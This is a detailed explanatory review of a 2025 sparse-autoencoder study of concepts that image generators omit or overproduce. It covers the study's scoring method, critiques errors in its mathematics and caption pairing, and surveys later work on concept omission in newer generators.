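# Conceptual Blindspots in Image Generators: The Sparse-Autoencoder Study Co-authored by Maneesh Agrawala

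## What the study asks and the tools it builds on

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written prompt. Conceptual blindspots are visual concepts that occur in a generator's training data but that the generator leaves out of its images or gets wrong. The term comes from *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* by Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025). They compared real images with images that four generators made from the same captions.

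Four researchers wrote the study: Matyas Bohacek and Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford University's computer science department, Thomas Fel of Harvard's Kempner Institute, and Ekdeep Singh Lubana of the CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence, also at Harvard. Bohacek and Fel contributed equally as first authors. The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 24 June 2025, under computer graphics, and it appeared in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Agrawala is a professor who works on computer graphics, human-computer interaction and visualization. In 2023 he wrote an essay against AI tools whose output people cannot predict. Stanford's page *Maneesh Agrawala* lists Bohacek among his current students, postdocs and visitors.

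The authors start from failures that many users know. Image generators draw hands with six fingers, miscount objects that should appear in groups of four, and mishandle negations ("a room without a chair") and relations between objects. These errors are surprising because a large collection of web images should contain many hands and groups of four. Most of the evidence was anecdotal, though, and anecdotes favour errors that people notice. A sixth finger is easy to spot, but someone could use a generator for months without learning that it cannot draw a bird feeder. So the authors ask whether the known failures are isolated or the visible part of a systematic problem that affects many concepts. They took the word "blindspot" from psychology, where it describes people who make biased decisions despite having seen evidence against them.

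### Generators and their training data

The four generators are Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all downloadable diffusion models from 2022 and 2023. A diffusion model starts with an array of random numbers, or noise. A neural network takes the array and the prompt and estimates how much of the array is noise. The program subtracts part of that estimate and runs the network again on what remains. The study used 50 of these steps for three of the generators and 100 for Kandinsky. A second network then decodes the final array into a picture.

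The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run. One picture without a bird feeder is therefore very weak evidence of a blindspot. Identifying one requires comparing large sets of pictures and knowing what was in the training data.

Outsiders do not know what data most commercial generators were trained on. The four in this study are easier to examine because their developers trained them wholly or partly on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the collection from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They kept images that came with alt-text, the short description that a screen reader can read aloud in place of a picture, and used that text as the caption. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to remove pairs with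 low scores. This step removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

Some captions of this kind describe the picture, and others are product names or keywords meant for search engines. LAION withdrew the original release of the collection after researchers found illegal images of child abuse in it, so Bohacek and colleagues drew their sample from a filtered re-release. Many of its links no longer worked, so they checked each one and sampled until they had 10,000 usable pairs. They then gave all 10,000 captions to every generator, which gave them a real image and a generated counterpart for each caption.

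The pairing keeps the subject matter of the two sets roughly equal, but the images can still differ in details the captions leave out. If a caption is only a product name, the real photograph may show a wooden table that the caption doesn't mention, so the generator had no information about it. Some of these differences will average out over 10,000 pairs, but a generator that fills every gap with the same stock background will still produce images that look different from those on the web.

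### From pictures to concepts

The study needs a description of what each image contains, because two photographs of bird feeders have hardly any pixels in common and comparing them pixel by pixel would be useless. It produces this description in two stages.

The first stage is DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that turns an image into lists of numbers called features. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images without captions or labels. They used two versions of one network, a "student" and a "teacher", which receive crops of the same image. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's settings are a running average of the student's earlier ones. The student also receives images with some patches masked, and has to match what the teacher computes for those patches from the whole image. The easiest way to produce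 matching outputs for two different crops of a dog is to compute numbers that depend on the dog rather than on the exact position of each pixel.

Training without text is useful for this study because some of the concepts it reports, like wood grain in the background or the shadow under an animal, rarely appear in captions. Oquab and colleagues point out that captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model that learns from them can lose visual detail that nobody wrote down.

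A single number in a DINOv2 feature may not represent anything a person could name. The second stage addresses this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each feature as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary learned from data. The encoder assigns every dictionary entry an activation, a number that is zero for nearly all entries and positive for a few. The decoder then multiplies each entry by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that this sum is as close as possible to the original feature, under a limit on how many entries may be active at once.

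In a toy example, a feature has three numbers and the dictionary has four entries. An image produces the feature (3, 2, 4), and the SAE may use at most two entries.

| Dictionary entry | Its direction | Activation for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Wood grain | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Shadow | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Round disc | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Palm tree | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 5 |

Five times the palm-tree entry is (3, 0, 4) and twice the shadow entry is (0, 2, 0), which add up to (3, 2, 4). Three times the wood-grain entry, twice the shadow entry and four times the disc entry give the same feature, but that combination exceeds the limit on active entries because it uses three. The limit is therefore the reason the feature is read as "a palm tree and a shadow" rather than "wood, a shadow and a disc". The limit also lets a dictionary hold more concepts than the feature has numbers, as this one does with four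 entries for three numbers.

The study's dictionary has 32,000 entries, which the authors call concepts. At most five can be active for any one input. Unlike those in the table, the entries don't come with names, so a person has to look at the images, and the parts of images, that activate an entry most strongly and decide what they have in common.

Fel, Lubana and their co-authors found in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that small changes to the training data can give an ordinary SAE a substantially different dictionary. A list of missing concepts would be of little use if the concepts changed from one training run to the next, so the study uses that paper's archetypal variant, RA-SAE, which ties each dictionary entry to a mixture of real data.

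A stable dictionary can still be incomplete. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE carries assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts it can detect. Fel is also an author of that paper. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that DINOv2's features are sparse sums of nearly independent directions as a working baseline. Two of the people who built the method have thus published reasons to treat its 32,000 concepts as one possible inventory of what images contain.

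Bohacek and colleagues treat each generator as a black box and use the SAE to analyse only the finished pictures. This lets them measure very different generators with the same dictionary, including, in principle, generators whose internals are secret. However, the measurement can't show at which point inside the generator a concept was lost. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) instead applies SAEs inside a diffusion model to follow how it forms an image.

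### What existing measures miss

Researchers already had several ways to grade generators. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. FID passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises each set by the average μ of its features and their covariance Σ, which records how the features spread and vary together. The score is the distance between the two summaries:

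FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image had only a single feature, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A generator whose average is off by 3 but whose standard deviation is right would then score 9, and so would one with the right average but a standard deviation of 2 where the real images have 5. The score therefore can't distinguish a generator that draws the wrong things from one that draws too narrow a range of things. Heusel and colleagues' own tests show that different problems also raise FID with real pictures, since it rises both when they blur photographs of celebrities and when they mix in unrelated images.

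FID compares the distributions of real and generated images, and a generator that loses variety will normally score worse because of the covariance term. FID cannot identify which concept is missing, but Bohacek and colleagues are a little unfair in describing it as a coarse measure of realism that does not capture failures of distribution.

CLIPScore measures how well one image matches one text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions, and others now use it to grade generated images. CLIP converts the image and the text into two vectors, and the score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero. The measure is fairly good at detecting errors in what a caption mentions. When Hessel and colleagues swapped one noun in a correct caption for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the correct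 version scored higher 87 per cent of the time. The study's introduction groups CLIPScore with measures of diversity and coverage, though it measures neither. A generator that puts the same wooden background behind every product could score well on every image, because the captions don't mention backgrounds.

Surveys, in which people inspect generated images and report what is wrong, find specific failures, but they are slow, and each new generator needs a new survey. They also depend on participants noticing problems, and it is hard to notice that something is missing from a picture that looks fine.

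### Mode collapse and the study's forerunner

The idea that a generator may silently leave things out is older than text-to-image models. It goes back to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. GANs suffer from mode collapse, in which most of the output comes from a few "modes", or clusters of similar examples in the data, and whole kinds of image go missing. In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), Ke Li and Jitendra Malik distinguish precision, the ability to produce plausible samples, from recall, the ability to cover the full diversity of the data. A model that devotes all its capacity to a few modes can easily achieve high precision while its recall stays low.

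A blindspot is finer-grained. Bohacek and colleagues give the example of a generator that draws an object well but never on a white background. The generator is missing one element that should appear in many kinds of picture, rather than a whole kind of object.

The closest forerunner is *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for what differs between real and generated images. Scores such as FID measure only how far apart the two sets are. They took GANs that each produced one type of scene, such as bedrooms or churches, and ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, over 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Then they compared the area that each class covered. A church GAN produced too few people, cars and fences. It left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, and the pictures looked good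 without them. Rarity alone did not explain the omissions, because the GAN handled fountains better than people, although people were more common in the real photographs.

Bau and colleagues also compared two random samples of real bedroom photographs to see how much they would differ by chance alone. The two samples differed by 5.57 on the summary score, where lower is better. Of the three bedroom GANs, the best scored 22.6 against the real images and the worst scored 428.4.

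The 2025 study cites Bau and colleagues' work when it contrasts blindspots with mode collapse, which it describes as concerning entire images. That distinction is too sharp, since Bau and colleagues were already counting objects within scenes. The larger difference is in the vocabulary. A segmentation network can detect only classes chosen in advance, and a list of 336 objects will not include the blank part of a document or the gloss on a DVD. The SAE's dictionary is about a hundred times longer and is learned from the data. The newer study also examines generators that accept any prompt, while Bau and colleagues tested models that could each draw only one type of scene.

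The informal definition of a blindspot covers concepts that are absent from generated images and concepts that are misrepresented in them. Measuring how strongly a concept appears across thousands of images works well for absent concepts, such as a bird feeder that never turns up. It is less clearly suited to misrepresented ones, such as a six-fingered hand, which may still register as a hand. The authors also count overrepresented concepts as blindspots, though the everyday word hardly suggests this. For example, a generator can put palm trees or wooden backgrounds into its pictures far more often than real images contain them.

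## How the method scores a missing or overproduced concept

Bohacek and colleagues score a concept by comparing its average activation in the 10,000 real images with its average activation in their generated counterparts. A score of 0.5 means the two averages are equal. The researchers call a concept a suppressed blindspot if it scores below 0.1 and an exaggerated one if it scores above 0.9.

### From a caption to two lists of activations

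Each generator makes one 512-by-512-pixel picture per caption at its default settings. The default guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, is 7.5 for three of the generators and 4.0 for Kandinsky. High guidance tends to make pictures more alike, so a concept that is missing at the default setting might appear more often at a lower one. The PixArt version in the study is designed for 1,024-pixel pictures, so some of its errors may come from running it at half that size.

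DINOv2 then converts the real image and the generated one into 261 tokens each, which are lists of numbers. Nearly every token describes one small square patch of the picture. The SAE allows at most five active entries per token, so an image could activate up to 1,305 concepts, although neighbouring patches usually share some.

To compare whole images, the program has to turn a concept's 261 activations into one number, and the result depends on how it does this. If a bird feeder covers ten patches and its concept has an activation of 8 in each and 0 elsewhere, the maximum over the image is 8 but the average is only 0.31. The authors released their SAE on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but its documentation there, *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k*, does not describe this step.

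The procedure takes little computing time to repeat. Making 10,000 pictures with each generator took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and computing the scores took about three more.

### A dictionary that stays the same between runs

Ordinary SAEs are unstable because they can place their entries anywhere in the space of features, and many different dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well. The archetypal variant restricts the choice by making every entry a weighted average of real features:

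D = WA

A is a table with one real feature per row, and D is the dictionary, with one entry per row. Each row of W holds the weights for one entry. The weights cannot be negative, and each row must sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the features (3, 2, 4) and (1, 0, 2) give the entry (2.5, 1.5, 3.5). An entry can therefore lie between real features but not outside the region they occupy.

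W would need a column for each of the hundreds of millions of features in the training data. *Archetypal SAE* therefore groups similar features and replaces A with a smaller table, C, of 32,000 group averages. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, also adds a small correction Λ to each entry, so that D = WC + Λ. Bohacek and colleagues use the name RA-SAE but print the strict formula, D = WA, and state that every entry lies within the range of the data. In RA-SAE, an entry can fall slightly outside that range. This error in their description has no obvious effect on the results.

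To measure stability, Fel, Lubana and their co-authors trained each type of SAE four times with different random starting values. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. On DINOv2 features, RA-SAE scored 0.927 and an ordinary SAE with a fixed number of active entries scored 0.542. They interpret a score of about 0.5 to mean, very roughly, that half the concepts reappear in the next run and half are new. RA-SAE reconstructed the features almost as accurately as the ordinary SAE, capturing 89.3 per cent of their variation against 89.5 per cent.

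These figures come from a dictionary of 2,000 concepts, of which about 200 could be active at once. The blindspot study uses 32,000 concepts, of which at most five can be active at once. The released model's documentation gives no stability or reconstruction figure for that setting.

A second test in *Archetypal SAE* helps show whether the dictionary entries match real objects. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object had its own entry. On DINOv2 features, RA-SAE was right 94 per cent of the time and the ordinary SAE 81 per cent. This is encouraging, but the researchers set each dictionary's size to the exact number of object types, between 9 and 20, and nobody knows the right number for photographs from the web.

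### The score and its thresholds

The energy difference for concept k is

δ(k) = σ(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The paper's appendix adds that the authors applied the sigmoid with a "temperature" of 0.8. By the usual convention this means dividing the difference by 0.8 first, which pushes scores away from 0.5.

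Some invented averages show how the score behaves:

| Concept | Mean, real | Mean, generated | δ | δ with temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker in generated images | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Equally strong in both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Much stronger in generated images | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| Rare, and never generated | 0.1 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.469 |

The concept in the top row is a suppressed blindspot at a temperature of 0.8 and an ordinary concept when no temperature is applied. One of the study's analyses uses a temperature of 0.4, which would lower the concept's score to 0.007. The number of blindspots found in a generator therefore depends on a scoring setting unrelated to the generator.

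The ranking of the concepts is more reliable than the 0.1 cutoff. The appendix correctly proves that δ always rises with the difference between the averages, so the most suppressed concept stays at the top of the list at any temperature. The authors conclude that the score needs no calibration, which is true for ranking concepts by that difference but not for deciding which fall below 0.1.

The averages also combine how often a concept is active with how strongly. Fel and colleagues describe an SAE's activations as a record of which concepts are active, how often and to what degree. A concept with an activation of 5 in 40 per cent of images and one with an activation of 10 in 20 per cent both have a mean of 2. A low score can therefore mean that a generator seldom draws something, or that it draws it often but only faintly or in part.

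### Errors in the mathematics

The paper also writes δ as a ratio of probabilities, p′/(p + p′), where p is the probability of the concept in the real images and p′ its probability in the generated ones. It takes each probability to be proportional to exp(−energy), with the activation as the energy. The formula comes from physics, where states of low energy are the most probable, whereas activations are high when a concept is present.

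As a result, the second form reverses the first. For averages of 2.5 in real images and 0.5 in generated ones, p is proportional to e^(−2.5), or 0.08, and p′ to e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The ratio is 0.88, so a concept that is five times weaker in the generated images looks almost exaggerated. Removing the minus sign gives 0.12 again. The study's scores seem to come from the first form, since the concepts it lists as suppressed are ones that the generators fail to draw. The mistake is probably only in the notation, but anyone who programs the score from the second form will swap the two kinds of blindspot.

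The appendix contains another slip in its estimate of how much chance affects the score. Suppose a concept's activation can vary over a range of M, and let L = M/4. With n pairs of images, the appendix puts the probability of an error larger than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²/L²). The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which requires adding up the squares of the largest effect that each image can have on the score. That effect is L/n and there are 2n images, so the sum is 2n × (L/n)² = 2L²/n. The inequality then gives an exponent of −nε²/L², half the size of the printed one.

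The appendix mentions values of up to 10. With M = 10 and 10,000 pairs, the chance of an error above 0.05 is at most 3.7 per cent, whereas the printed formula gives 0.07 per cent. A temperature of 0.8 makes the sigmoid steeper and raises the 3.7 per cent limit to 15 per cent.

These are worst cases, and the typical error is far smaller. For a concept with an activation of 10 in one out of a hundred images, sampling error shifts δ by about 0.0025. So 10,000 pairs are enough to estimate the averages of all but the rarest concepts.

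The appendix also contains a theorem that FID, a measure of the distance between real and generated images, hardly changes when computed from SAE activations instead of the original features. The theorem treats the SAE as multiplication by the dictionary, which preserves every distance under the theorem's assumptions, so FID would not change at all. The real SAE also sets all but five activations to zero. The theorem omits this step, so it doesn't cover the activations that the study compares.

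### Why rare concepts should score close to 0.5

A more serious problem, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that a concept can disappear completely and still score close to perfect balance. A concept with an activation of 10 in 1 per cent of real images has a mean of 0.1. If the generator never draws it, the difference is −0.1 and the score is about 0.47.

To score below 0.1 at a temperature of 0.8, a concept's average activation must be at least 1.76 lower in generated images than in real ones. If activations never exceed 10, the concept must appear in at least 18 per cent of the real images, even if the generator never produces it. Bird feeders do not appear in 18 per cent of web images, yet they are one of the study's main examples of a suppressed blindspot. The authors also report that rare concepts show the largest discrepancies, whereas a plain average should pull their scores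 towards 0.5.

The most likely explanation is that Bohacek and colleagues rescaled the activations or averaged them in a way that the formula omits. They might, for example, have divided each concept's activations by their typical size, or averaged only over images in which the concept is active. The preprint's appendix calls the sigmoid part of a "normalization" but gives no formula for one, and the Hugging Face documentation doesn't describe one either. An online summary of the ICLR version prints the same two forms of δ and mentions no extra step. The analysis code is public, so a reader who wants to reproduce the scores can check what was averaged before relying on the printed formula.

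Until that is clear, the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 can't be translated into how often a concept appears. A later method, *RAIGen*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks specifically for rare attributes, meaning features that are scarce in the data but that a generator still encodes internally.

### How far to trust the dictionary

The SAE was trained for 50 passes over ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly animals and everyday objects. The study then applied it to LAION's web images, which include many more advertisements, book covers, forms and logos. The archetypal constraint makes this mismatch worse because it keeps every concept close to a mixture of ImageNet features. If a web image contains something that matches none of the SAE's concepts, the SAE activates the nearest ones instead. For instance, a spreadsheet might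 register as window blinds, and a generator that cannot draw spreadsheets would seem to underproduce blinds.

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis misses any concept that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly. Lettering may be one such concept. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it could produce much the same features for a shop sign with garbled letters as for a readable one, and the score would not reflect the error.

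Research since the study, much of it by Fel and Lubana themselves, has raised a different problem. An SAE entry is a single direction that can only be more or less active, but many concepts vary in several ways at once. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give the example of a tree, which can be small or tall, green or bare, a birch or a willow. They used a new method that represents each concept by a block of directions, and applied it to DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. Even when a block had 16 directions, most concepts used the equivalent of two to four.

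Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested what an ordinary SAE does with such concepts. They built artificial features by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and measured how well each method recovered the separate shapes. The block methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, while the SAE recovered about 53 per cent because it split each shape among several entries.

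The same splitting occurs in a real model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on the features of Llama 3.1, a language model, and looked at how they represent calendar years. Some entries became active for years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. No single entry represented "year", and the information was present only in the whole group of entries.

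A single fault in a generator can appear in a list of blindspots as both a missing concept and an overproduced one. Suppose shadows in real photographs range from faint to black, but a generator draws only black ones. If the SAE has one entry for faint shadows and another for black ones, the first will score low and the second high.

Neither paper tested the study's own SAE, and the second dealt with language rather than images. But an RA-SAE entry is still a single direction, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the problem. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that ordinary SAEs differ between runs because one continuous concept can be divided up in many equally good ways. If so, the archetypal constraint makes different runs produce the same division, but doesn't make that division the right one. Stability is therefore weak evidence that the 32,000 entries are concepts a person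 would recognise.

The harshest evidence against SAEs comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In a synthetic test with known features, SAEs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. The researchers also compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their entries, against 0.90 for the trained ones. Entries that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence that training has found the concepts a model uses.

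The blindspot study, however, uses DINOv2 only to compare pictures, so an entry is useful if it responds to the same visible thing in real and generated images, whether or not DINOv2 itself relies on it. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on similar grounds in *Position*. They argue that SAEs may be a weak tool for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones, and finding gaps that nobody thought to look for is a discovery task. Repeating the analysis with a partly random SAE would show how much the results depend on the learned dictionary.

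The theory behind δ assumes that concepts are independent of one another, that the process that turns them into an image is reversible, and that DINOv2's directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. These are strong assumptions, and real images violate at least the first, since bird feeders tend to appear with birds. Bohacek and colleagues reply that the method remains informative even when its assumptions fail. This is reasonable for large differences. The same DINOv2 and SAE process both the real and the generated images, so many of their faults affect both sets alike, and a large gap in an entry's activation still means that the two sets differ in some way. The reply is weaker for an entry's exact score, and it doesn't establish that the difference lies in the object named by the entry's label.

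## What the study found in four image generators

Stable Diffusion (SD) 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky 2.1 all leave out some visual concepts and overproduce others. Bohacek and colleagues compared the scores of all 32,000 concepts, where 0.5 means a concept is equally strong in real and generated images. The scores for all four generators lean towards omission. These generators date from 2022 and 2023, so the findings describe an older generation of tools.

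| Generator | Skewness of the scores | Correlation with SD 1.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | −0.40 | – |
| SD 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | −0.23 | 0.46 |

Skewness measures whether the scores extend further to one side of their average than the other. It is negative for all four generators, so the longer tail consists of concepts that are too weak in generated images.

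A negative skewness doesn't mean that most concepts are suppressed. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have a skewness of −1.5, although four of the five concepts are too common. Counts of the concepts scoring below 0.1 and above 0.9 would be more informative, but the preprint doesn't give them.

The dictionary may also cause part of the lean. The SAE learned its concepts from real photographs, so a generated picture can lack any of them. An oddity that occurs only in generated pictures, such as melted fingers, has no entry of its own, so it can't count as exaggerated. Bohacek and colleagues also report no comparison between two samples of real photographs, which would help show how far the scores spread by chance. Bau and colleagues did make this comparison.

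The correlations show that SD 1.5 shares most of its pattern with SD 2.1, which has a similar design and training, and much less with the other two. The authors attribute the blindspots shared by all four generators to the training data. Some of the agreement could come from the test itself, because every generator received the same captions and was compared with the same real images. Anything the captions leave out may score low for all four.

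The authors also mapped the concepts, placing those with similar activation patterns close together. Suppressed concepts formed clusters on the map, which the authors interpreted as a sign of shared causes. But concepts that occur in the same pictures will tend to disappear together anyway. If a generator rarely produces documents, it will also produce fewer white margins, columns of print and signatures, so a list of suppressed concepts can overstate the number of separate faults.

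### Examples of missing and overproduced concepts

The plain white area of a document is the clearest case of a concept missing from all four generators. In the study's example, the caption refers to it, but none of the four pictures contains it. Pans are a blindspot only for Kandinsky. The other three generators drew a pan from the same caption, so the caption was enough to prompt one.

The exaggerated concepts include wooden backgrounds, palm trees and the shadows under animals. In real photographs these shadows vary and are often soft, but the generators drew them as nearly solid black. The researchers found no clear case of a concept that only one generator exaggerates, so they concluded that exaggeration is roughly universal. This evidence is weak, because they searched by hand through the extremes of a very long list and could easily have missed such a concept.

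The authors named these concepts by hand, but they also tried to automate the naming with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They showed it an image of a ring in front of a wooden background, with a heatmap that marked the wood, and it described the ring. Longer explanations of the heatmap didn't help. GPT-4o named the wood texture only after they masked out the rest of the image. The researchers judged these trials by eye, without a set of correct labels, so automatic labelling of the whole dictionary remains unproven.

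### The stress test

The most direct evidence comes from a test of two suppressed concepts. The researchers asked GPT-4o for 50 prompts that highlight a concept and generated five images from each. They ranked the images with the SAE, then reviewed all of them by hand.

Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, though it sometimes produced part of one, such as a holder or a string. SD 1.5, for which the feeder was not a blindspot, could draw it. Kandinsky could draw glossy DVD discs, but SD 1.5 generally could not, though it occasionally produced a round hole.

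This is good evidence for these two blindspots. The prompts explicitly asked for the object, and each object appeared when the researchers used the other generator, so neither poor prompts nor a gap in the SAE's dictionary explains the failures. But these are only two concepts, hand-picked from 32,000. The paper doesn't report success rates or whether the reviewers knew which generator made each picture.

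Bohacek and colleagues sometimes claim more than this. They write in one heading that generators "cannot produce unseen concepts", and elsewhere they describe generators as completely unable to draw suppressed concepts, whatever the prompt. The word "unseen" is confusing, because a blindspot is by definition a concept that the training data contains. The stress test also doesn't establish complete inability. Even 250 failures in 250 attempts wouldn't rule out a success rate of about 1.2 per cent, since a generator with that rate would fail every time in roughly one such test out of 20.

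### How a vague caption can look like a blindspot

Outside the stress test, the prompts are web captions, which are often vague. For example, a shop's photograph of a frying pan might have the caption "Model 4417, free delivery". A generator given only those words may draw a cardboard box. In that pair, the pan then counts as missing, even if the generator could draw one on request. The authors acknowledge that vague or noisy captions explain some of the largest differences between individual pairs.

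In theory, averaging over many pairs reduces this problem. If 30 of 100 real photographs with captions of this kind show pans, a generator that had learned the full range of images that accompany such captions would also draw pans in about 30 of its 100 images. Only about nine of those would be paired with a real photograph of a pan, but the two averages would match and the concept would score 0.5.

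Real generators don't sample so evenly. At high guidance they tend to produce typical pictures, so one of them might draw a box every time. The pan's score would then fall, and the generated images would differ from the real ones. The fault would be that the generator seldom draws pans unasked, but the energy difference can't distinguish this from being unable to draw them. Separating captions that name the concept from those that don't would help, as would more stress tests.

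The same preference for typical pictures can make a stock setting, such as a wooden background, score as exaggerated.

### Rarity, copying, preference tuning and pairings

Bohacek and colleagues link blindspots to rarity. They plotted how often each concept was active in the real images against the size of its discrepancy, and found larger discrepancies for rare concepts, especially suppressed ones. They suggest giving rare material more weight in training.

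The count covers only the 10,000 sampled images, so it is a poor estimate of how common a rare concept is in the training data. The pattern also probably depends on the unstated rescaling of the activations. If that rescaling puts rare and common concepts on the same scale, chance will produce large discrepancies among the rare ones. For example, if a concept should appear in four images out of 10,000, a generator that draws it at the right rate will still produce it once or not at all in about 9 per cent of such samples.

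The researchers also compared individual pairs of real and generated images by measuring the distance between their lists of activations. In the closest pairs they saw repeated templates, such as the same garment outline or arrangement of objects, and concluded that the generators had memorised pictures from their training data. This is plausible, but it rests on visual inspection. Two plain product shots of a T-shirt can contain almost the same concepts without one being a copy of the other. Stronger evidence would be a training image that the generator reproduces almost exactly from different starting noise.

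The researchers used the same distance to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the one that people preferred. SD 1.5 trained with DPO had a lower median distance from the real images, and a narrower spread, than the ordinary version. The researchers infer that DPO brings the mix of concepts in generated images closer to that of real images.

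The distance can't establish this, because it favours average-looking pictures over varied ones. Suppose half the real photographs behind a caption contain a shadow with an activation of 10 and half contain none. A generator that draws the same shadow in a random half of its pictures has the right frequency, but its average squared difference from the paired photographs is 50. For a generator that always draws a faint shadow with an activation of 5, the average is only 25. A smaller distance can therefore accompany a loss of variety, which earlier critics attributed to this kind of training. Scores for individual concepts before and after DPO would be a better test.

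The last result concerns which concepts occur together. The generated images contained about as many co-occurring pairs of concepts as the real ones, but many of the pairs were different. The 100 strongest co-occurrence patterns also matched only partly. The authors suggest that these differences might explain failures in scenes with several objects, but they did not test this.

There are about 512 million possible pairs of 32,000 concepts, so a second sample of 10,000 real images would also contain many pairs that the first lacks. Without comparing two samples of real images, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the generators. The similar totals are also less surprising because the SAE applies the same limit on active concepts to every image.

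### Omission in newer generators

Newer generators still omit things named in a prompt, especially when it names several. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, studied FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, two downloadable generators from 2024. They gave each one prompts naming two to six objects and scored whether the pictures contained them. The bottom row of the table shows the results expected if FLUX.1-Dev had a 90 per cent chance of drawing each object, regardless of whether it drew the others.

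| Objects in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| FLUX.1-Dev with the researchers' correction | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Independent 90 per cent chances | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The actual scores fell much faster than they would have if the objects' chances were independent, so the objects seem to interfere with one another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score fell similarly, from 0.82 with two objects to 0.24 with six.

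Both generators process the words of the prompt and the patches of the picture together, so the numbers that represent a word such as "book" change as a book takes shape. Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these numbers, and the best one detected with 91 per cent accuracy whether the object was missing from the finished picture. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the numbers for missing and present objects, and pushed the numbers further in the "missing" direction during generation. The generator then drew the object more often. With six objects, FLUX.1-Dev's score more than doubled. The generator could therefore draw at least some of the missing objects, which a study of finished pictures alone could not have shown.

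Commercial systems do better, but they also leave things out. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four of them on 48 difficult prompts taken from descriptions of photographs. One language model wrote a checklist for each picture, and a second marked the picture against it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The top two lost points mainly for wrong counts and malformed shapes, while Ideogram more often omitted requested elements. One prompt was for a mailbox shaped like a car, with an address on its sign. All four wrote the address correctly, but FLUX.2 and Ideogram drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels.

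The marking was not always consistent. In FLUX.2's mailbox picture, the marking model marked the sign as reading exactly as requested but also deducted points for garbled characters on it. Without that deduction, the picture would have scored 61 instead of 50. Google also made the marking model, so its system's small lead over FLUX.2 means little. The gap of about 17 points between the top two and the others is more convincing.

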